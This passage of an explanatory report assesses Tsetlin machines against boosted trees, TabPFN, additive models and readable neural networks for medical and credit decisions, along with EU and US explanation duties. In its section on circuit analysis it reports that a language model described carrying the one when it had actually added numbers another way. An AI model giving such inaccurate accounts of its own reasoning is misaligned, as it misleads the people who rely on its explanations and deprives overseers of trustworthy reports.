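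Another study from 2023, *Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-based Premature Ventricular Contraction Identification*, looked for a kind of premature heartbeat in ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It reported accuracy comparable to convolutional neural networks on the MIT-BIH database, in which cardiologists labelled the beats. The database has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Beats from the same person look alike, so the number of people limits how far the result generalises, even though the recordings contain many beats. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (October 2025) still listed a test on real ECGs as the next step for a flexible chip that could one day be worn on the skin.

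The most detailed clinical study, *Prediction of the infecting organism in peritoneal dialysis patients with acute peritonitis* (Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues, 2025), covers 82 adults admitted to a Cardiff hospital between 2008 and 2016. Peritoneal dialysis treats kidney failure by using the lining of the abdomen as a filter, which can become infected. Laboratory cultures can take days to identify the bacteria, so the researchers tried to predict the result from 49 measurements of the immune response in the abdominal fluid.

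A single machine that sorted patients into five groups was right 59.6% of the time, against 36.6% for a neural network. The researchers then split the problem into four yes/no steps, each with its own machine of 20 clauses per class. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the patients and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating until every patient has been tested. The last column shows the score from always naming the larger group.

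| Step | Patients | Tsetlin machine | Neural network | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, or bacteria found | 19 and 63 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| Gram-negative, or Gram-positive | 17 and 46 | 92.1% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| Streptococcal, or other Gram-positive | 15 and 31 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| Coagulase-negative staphylococci, or other | 21 and 10 | 100% | 67.6% | 67.7% |

The neural network was a very weak baseline. At two of the four steps, it did no better than always predicting the larger group. Tarasyuk and colleagues gave it 13,000 hidden units, far too many for a few dozen patients, to match the number of Tsetlin automata. Logistic regression or a short decision tree would have been a more useful comparison.

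The Tsetlin machine's scores are probably too high as well. The researchers chose the value of s that performed best at each step, apparently on the same patients. The perfect score at the last step comes from test groups of about six people. Errors also add up across steps, and multiplying the accuracies gives about 80% for a patient who has to pass through all four.

To produce the rules they print, Tarasyuk and colleagues took the best machine from the cross-validation and removed measurements and clauses while accuracy stayed at about 95%. This left eight measurements and 16 clauses for telling Gram-negative from Gram-positive bacteria. The reported accuracies for the four steps match whole-number counts over all the patients: 78 of 82, 60 of 63, 44 of 46 and 30 of 31. Most of those patients had been in the training data, so the accuracies don't measure how well the rules work on new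 patients. The chosen measurements overlap by 84.6% with those from an earlier study, but that study used the same patients.

Still, this is a sensible use of a Tsetlin machine because the model is small, doctors can check each range against what they know about immunity, and a cheap test strip could report such ranges directly. The researchers leave testing on independent patients to future work. No published study appears to have tested a Tsetlin machine's diagnoses at an outside hospital, and no Tsetlin machine seems to be in use in patient care.

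### The competition on tabular data

Boosted trees are the usual choice for accuracy on tabular data. They are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?*, found that ensembles of trees beat neural networks on 45 datasets of around 10,000 examples. Nobody can read hundreds of trees that all add to one score, so these models are opaque in practice.

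Neural networks have since caught up on small tables. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial datasets. The user gives it the whole training table and the new cases, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. In November 2025, its developers released TabPFN-2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and reported that it beat boosted trees with default settings on every small or medium-sized classification dataset in their tests.

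This matters for Rudin's argument because the readable model now has to match a stronger baseline. A model that wins consistently can still win by a small margin, and no model can predict the part of an outcome that is pure chance. But TabPFN was built for datasets the size of the bankruptcy, heart and peritonitis data, and nobody appears to have compared it with a Tsetlin machine on them. The older comparisons with XGBoost and tiny neural networks can't show whether clause-based models are as accurate as TabPFN.

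Among readable models, the explainable boosting machine is the hardest to beat. Its score for a case is

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features,

and each f is a curve that a reader can look at. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) showed the value of this in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their additive model for pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more intensive care, but sending those patients home on the strength of it could have killed them. Doctors could see the mistake and remove the term. In a Tsetlin machine, "asthma" might appear in 50 clauses alongside other conditions, and removing its effect would be much messier.

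Sparse decision trees and rule lists are shorter still, and their algorithms have improved a lot. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches thoroughly near the top of a tree, where choices matter most, and uses shortcuts lower down. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) list every small tree that is nearly as good as the best. A court could look through that list for a tree that doesn't use the defendant's sex. Tsetlin machine training returns one machine per run, with no guarantee of how close it is to the best.

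### What clauses add to a list of ten rules

Votes can express some patterns, such as "at least 6 of these 7 warning signs", far more briefly than a rule list can. Tsetlin machines can also handle tens of thousands of features, as in the allergy study, where an exhaustive search for the best rule list would be infeasible. They learn from one example at a time, so a device can keep learning without storing its data.

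On the heart data, which has 13 columns, the best integer-weighted machine had only ten clauses, but they contained 226 literals, almost 23 each. A reader would have to check all of them and then add up the weights, which is harder than reading a list of ten short rules. The machine's F1 score was only 0.740, compared with 0.729 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.783 for the additive model.

The published results therefore give a bank or a court little reason to choose a Tsetlin machine over a rule list, a small tree or an additive model. There is more reason to choose one when the data combine a table with text or signals, because a single set of clauses can then cover all of the data. A study that compared these four methods on the same patients or borrowers, with a limit on the total number of literals, could change this judgement.

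### Confidence from the vote sum

Somebody who uses a model for important decisions also needs to know when not to trust it. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* derives a probability from the vote sum v and the target T. Suppose cases like x have the label 1 with probability p. A positive clause then gets Type I feedback, which tends to raise the vote sum, with probability

p × ½(1 − v/T),

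and Type II feedback, which tends to lower it, with probability

(1 − p) × ½(1 + v/T).

The vote sum should settle where the two are equal, which gives

p = ½(1 + v/T).

With T = 15 and a vote sum of 9, the estimate is ½(1 + 0.6) = 0.8. This estimate is correct if 80% of similar applicants repaid their loans.

The derivation assumes that each case has its own clauses, but real clauses fire on many different cases, so feedback from one case changes the vote sum of another. In simulations with eight kinds of case, the scores were in the right order, but their values shifted with s. They also fluctuated during training, and the researchers suggest averaging over several passes. A lender would also have to be careful with oversampling. If the training data repeat rare defaults until they make up half the examples, the formula estimates the risk in that artificial population.

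On a simple two-feature problem, the Tsetlin machine's scores fell back towards 0.5 outside the range of the training data, while a small neural network stayed confident there. This is promising for assessing unusual applicants, but the effect depended on a low s and weakened as s increased.

The only test on real data used CIFAR-10 photographs. The machine scores each class separately, and most images got a high score even though the machine was right only 65% of the time. Dividing the top score by the sum over all ten classes worked better. Among the 1,231 images where this ratio was at least 0.6, accuracy was 93.2%. A hospital with those figures could let the machine handle about 12% of cases and would have to send the rest to a doctor. The loss-guided training of Shende and colleagues addresses the same problem by improving calibration directly. Nobody has yet shown that either method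 gives reliable probabilities for patients or borrowers.

### Finding the changes that would reverse a decision

Refused applicants usually want to know what would have to change for them to be approved, which is called recourse. The loan model from the start shows why confidence matters for recourse. With T set to 2, the applicant with a stable income, a past default and high debt has a vote sum of −1, so the estimated probability for approval is 0.25. Paying off the debt raises the vote sum to 0 and the probability to 0.5, and the model approves the loan on a tie. If the bank required 0.75, the applicant would need a vote sum of +1, which no combination that includes a past default reaches, so nothing the applicant could do would be enough.

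Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, build this idea into a method called TRUST. The user picks a target confidence τ, and the software looks for the changed case x′ that is closest to the original x while satisfying

|M(x′) − τ| ≤ ε,

where M is the model's probability and ε is a small tolerance.

M comes from a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2024. The machine learns the probability of including each literal, randomly samples many versions of its clauses and measures how the answers vary. A clause that changes between samples counts as fragile.

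The paper's example is a 56-year-old breast cancer patient with nine affected lymph nodes, for whom the model predicts death within five years. One clause for survival requires an age of at most 73 and at most four affected nodes. Reducing the number of nodes from nine to four satisfies the clause, but there is a 22.5% chance that the limit tightens to three, in which case the clause stops firing. Reducing the number to two is safer. The example shows clearly why two similar changes can differ in reliability, but it is useless as advice because no patient can decide to have fewer affected lymph nodes. The method can restrict which features may change, and a real system would have to set those restrictions.

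Abeyrathna and colleagues tested TRUST on ten cases from each of four datasets: two artificial ones, iris flowers and the breast cancer data. They measured how often the new decision stayed the same after small random changes to the features. With a target of 0.85, it stayed the same every time on three datasets and 92.5% of the time on iris. The rates for two older methods ranged from 51% to 97%, but those methods worked on a neural network, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

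A target of 0.5 exposed two problems. With a tolerance of 0.1, the software accepts a probability of 0.4, which doesn't reverse the decision, and the average on iris was 0.417. On the breast cancer data, the search ended up at 0.883 on average and made larger changes than it had with a target of 0.85, so it had evidently missed much closer solutions.

An ordinary Tsetlin machine doesn't require this trial and error. The solver that checks robustness can hold a past default fixed and search for a way to reverse the decision by flipping one feature, then two, and so on, stopping at the first success. This would find the smallest possible change, or prove that none exists, at least for machines small enough for the solver to handle. If the model is a list of ten rules, an applicant could often find the change by hand.

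## What high-stakes decisions require and what neural networks now offer

The EU and the US both require explanations, but neither requires a bank or hospital to use a readable model. The explanations are for different people and purposes, so a Tsetlin machine can satisfy one requirement and help little with another.

### Who has to explain what to whom

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring, pricing health insurance and predicting reoffending. Annex I covers products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows these changes in a marked-up text of the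 Act.

The first three rows below follow the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, which give the amended wording of the Act. The last row follows *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

| Duty | Who explains to whom | Purpose of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | the system's maker, to the organisation that uses it | to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
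| AI Act, Article 14 | the maker, to the staff who oversee the system | to spot faults, interpret the output, override it or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation, to the person affected | to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit rules | the lender, to the refused applicant | to learn the principal reasons for the refusal |

The amendment left Article 86's formal start date at August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right follows the later timetable.

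Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so if a diagnostic device misreads a patient's scan, the patient generally has no right to an explanation under it. The article also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that for credit scoring, this other law is the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the logic and risks of an automated assessment.

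In 2022 the CFPB advised US lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving reasons. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, says lenders must still give reasons because the statute and the regulation require it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes to the regulation in July 2026, and a change to this duty is not among them. But US tenants and people who can't open a bank account have no similar right to reasons.

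### Whether a vote of clauses would meet these duties

Article 13 is the easiest to satisfy. The maker of a Tsetlin machine could hand over all the clauses along with the test results. But the article requires technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so a well-documented neural network may qualify too. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten post-hoc methods on how well they could support compliance. On a scale from 1 to 5, SHAP scores 5 for identifying all the features that affect an answer and no others, and LIME scores 2. These scores are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one.

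Article 14 concerns the staff who oversee a system in use. They can override or stop any kind of model. Noticing that it has gone wrong is harder, and being able to read its parts may not help. In the apartment-price experiment, people corrected fewer large mistakes when they could see the model's weights.

A customer refused by an automated system needs an explanation much shorter than the model. The EU's highest court considered what such an explanation must include after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the firm behind the check must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the customer can understand (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so a printout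 of 500 clauses would almost certainly be inadequate too.

The Court adds that it may help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Clauses suit this well, since the solver search and the TRUST method described earlier both look for such changes. But when Abeyrathna and colleagues tested TRUST, they cut their artificial training sets from 1,200 examples to 400 to keep training manageable, and a bank would have far more borrowers than that.

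The US rules require less detail. A lender must name the factors it actually scored, but it need not say how or why they counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating the threshold or the other conditions in the clause. The CFPB also considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help. The applicant would therefore never see much of what makes a clause informative.

Those few factors are awkward to choose when a model decides by a vote of clauses. Under one method that the CFPB accepts, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. This is easy with a scorecard or an additive model, where every factor has its own score. In the loan model, the clause "I and not D" casts one vote for two factors together, so neither has a separate score.

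A lender could instead change one factor at a time. For the refused applicant with a stable income, a past default and high debt, removing the default raises the vote sum from −1 to +1, while removing the debt raises it only to 0, so the notice would list the default first and the debt second. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of its examples, so a lender would have to test this method on real applicants to check that it qualifies.

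A denial is harder to explain when the machine approves only applicants with at least 11 of 21 features true. An applicant with eight true features has 13 false ones, all equally important. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but a list of 13 wouldn't help anyone. Any model that counts many equal votes has this problem.

Górski objects that explaining a decision differs from justifying it. A lender might accurately explain that a 55-year-old would have got the loan at 50, but that doesn't settle whether the lender may treat people that way. Clauses make such a rule easier to find, but someone still has to justify it legally.

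A readable model also doesn't help outsiders if its owner keeps it secret. The Court ruled that trade secrecy doesn't automatically justify refusing a customer's request. The company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Tables, images, text and open-ended tasks

The legal duties are strictest for decisions such as credit and hiring, which often start from a fixed table of facts. A readable model also sacrifices the least accuracy on this kind of data, as Rudin argued, although neural networks such as TabPFN now predict very well from small tables. Researchers have often tested clause learners on tabular data, mostly using small public datasets.

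Images are different. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared mammogram screening by two radiologists with screening by radiologists who used AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.

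Those percentages are shares of all the cancers that screening found or doctors diagnosed before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were only 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be chance. Together, the figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers, and some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial is still much stronger evidence than any benchmark, and running it did not require a readable network.

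Nobody appears to have tried a clause learner on mammograms. The breast cancer data in the Tsetlin machine papers are tables of measurements or patient histories, so the hard step of interpreting an image was already done. A 10 × 10 patch has about 12 million possible positions on a mammogram of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels, compared with 361 on an MNIST image. The best Tsetlin composite still reaches only 82.8% accuracy on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, so there is little reason to expect competitive results on mammograms. One-dimensional signals, such as those in the study of premature heartbeats, are more promising.

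*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the most striking medical result for free text. An AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

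Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the hardest cases, and a simulated patient can't be frightened or forgetful. But a gap of 33 points on typical cases means 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Giving those up for a readable model would be a very large loss, if such a model could do the task at all. The closest task a Tsetlin machine has done is detecting allergies in hospital records, which didn't require it to decide what to ask or to name a disease from an open-ended list.

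Neural agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, by reading files, writing code, running it and responding to the results. The closest tasks that clause learners appear to have attempted are small grids and CartPole. Other kinds of symbolic AI have made some progress on unfamiliar puzzles. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot, a symbolic program searcher, scored 13.33% on the public evaluation of ARC-AGI-2.

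Agents also change what people need to read. An agent may make thousands of small choices in a day, and a complete explanation of each would be useless. Overseers need a record of what the agent did, limits on what it can do, and a way to stop it. All of these can be built outside the model, whether or not it is readable.

### Making neural networks readable

If neural networks are much more capable, it may be better to make them readable than to replace them. Researchers have made progress toward readable networks in three main ways.

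The first is to train a network with very few connections. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each unit connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to be zero during training. They then removed every part a given task didn't need and studied what remained, called a circuit.

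One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

1. Two units near the input detect that there is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double.
2. Near the end of the text, an attention head, a part that retrieves information from earlier words, finds the opening mark.
3. It copies the type of that mark forward, and the network outputs a matching one.

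The circuit still did the task when the researchers disabled the rest of the network, and the network failed when they removed the circuit. Ordinary explanations can fail these two tests. Across the researchers' tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

However, these networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is far too small for the diagnostic or agent work above. The tasks were also simple enough for a person to know in advance what a sensible circuit might look like.

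A concept bottleneck makes a network predict named concepts first and then base its answer on them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find features such as bone spurs in knee X-rays and to predict the severity of arthritis from those features alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the prediction changes. Steerling-8B applies a similar idea to a language model, so readable concepts are no longer limited to tiny networks.

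However, the names can mislead. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that a concept's value can carry information unrelated to its name. For example, a score of 0.7 for bone spurs might also give the final stage information about the patient's age. In Steerling, part of each prediction also bypasses the readable concepts. No bottleneck explains how the network recognised a concept.

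Circuit analysis can work on networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more readable stand-in for parts of it and tracing how features affect each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it really did identify the state as an intermediate step.

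Their study also shows why a model's own account of its reasoning is not enough. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find its last digit. When asked how it did this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A lender that asked a language model why it had refused a loan could get a similarly plausible but false answer, which would break the rule that reasons must describe the factors actually scored.

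Circuit analysis is still slow and incomplete. The researchers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing even a short prompt could take hours. The method also studies a stand-in that differs from the real network, so some findings may be wrong.

Interpreting neural networks can have benefits that clauses have not yet matched. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing neural network, and taught them to grandmasters. People can learn new concepts this way only from a network that outperforms them.

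In credit decisions, these methods may show that a past default influenced a refusal, but they can't yet show that nothing else did. A small set of clauses can, because the clauses are the whole model. For mammograms, a hospital may care more about trial results than about a complete explanation, and a partial view of the network could still help it find faults. Readable networks are therefore a stronger alternative to clauses for images and text than for loan applications.

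### Combining networks and clauses

Mixed designs try to keep the strengths of both neural networks and logic learners. Most commonly, a network turns an image or text into features, and logical clauses use those features to make the decision. A reader can then follow how the decision was made from the features, but not how the network produced them.

How much this matters depends on whether a person can check the features. Suppose a network labels part of a mammogram "mass with an irregular edge", and a clause recommends a biopsy when there is such a mass and no earlier scan shows it. A radiologist can look at the image and disagree about the edge. Nobody can check EMB_POS_8, the unnamed network feature in the Manipuri study, in this way, and keywords from BERT's clusters are hard to check. Checkable features let people challenge the result, even though they can't see how the network found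 the mass.

Errors in the features still carry through to the clause. If a clause uses four features from a network, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. The clause may still look sensible when at least one is wrong. Limiting the network to named features can also discard faint, unnamed patterns, which may be part of why networks are good at reading scans.

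The same problem arises in lending. A bank could have a network infer "stable income" from years of card payments and pass that to the loan model. The model's clauses would still be readable, but a notice that listed only "income" would hide the network's inference, which is the most questionable step. EU customers are entitled to know which data went into a decision and how they were used, so an explanation would have to cover the network's inference as well as the clauses.

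Another option is to train clauses to imitate a network, as with the decision trees distilled from neural game policies. If the network still makes the decisions, the clauses are another post-hoc explanation. Sovrano and colleagues give decision trees used this way the lowest score for stability, because small changes in the data can produce a different tree. There is no obvious reason why imitation clauses would avoid this problem.

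Clauses can also check a network's answers. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a Tsetlin machine trained on past mistakes to flag doubtful answers flags 60 of the wrong ones and 5% of the 900 right ones. A person then reviews 105 cases, and 40 errors remain among the other 895. The error rate for unreviewed cases falls from 10% to about 4.5%. The reviewer can also read why the machine flagged a case, for example because the patient is very young and the scan is blurred.

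This helps with oversight under Article 14 but not much with Article 86, because a clause that explains a warning doesn't explain the network's answer. It also works only for mistakes that resemble past ones. For an agent, a person can write simple limits directly, such as "no payment above €100 without approval". Learned clauses would be useful for warning signs that people don't know in advance, but nobody appears to have tested a Tsetlin machine as a check on an agent.
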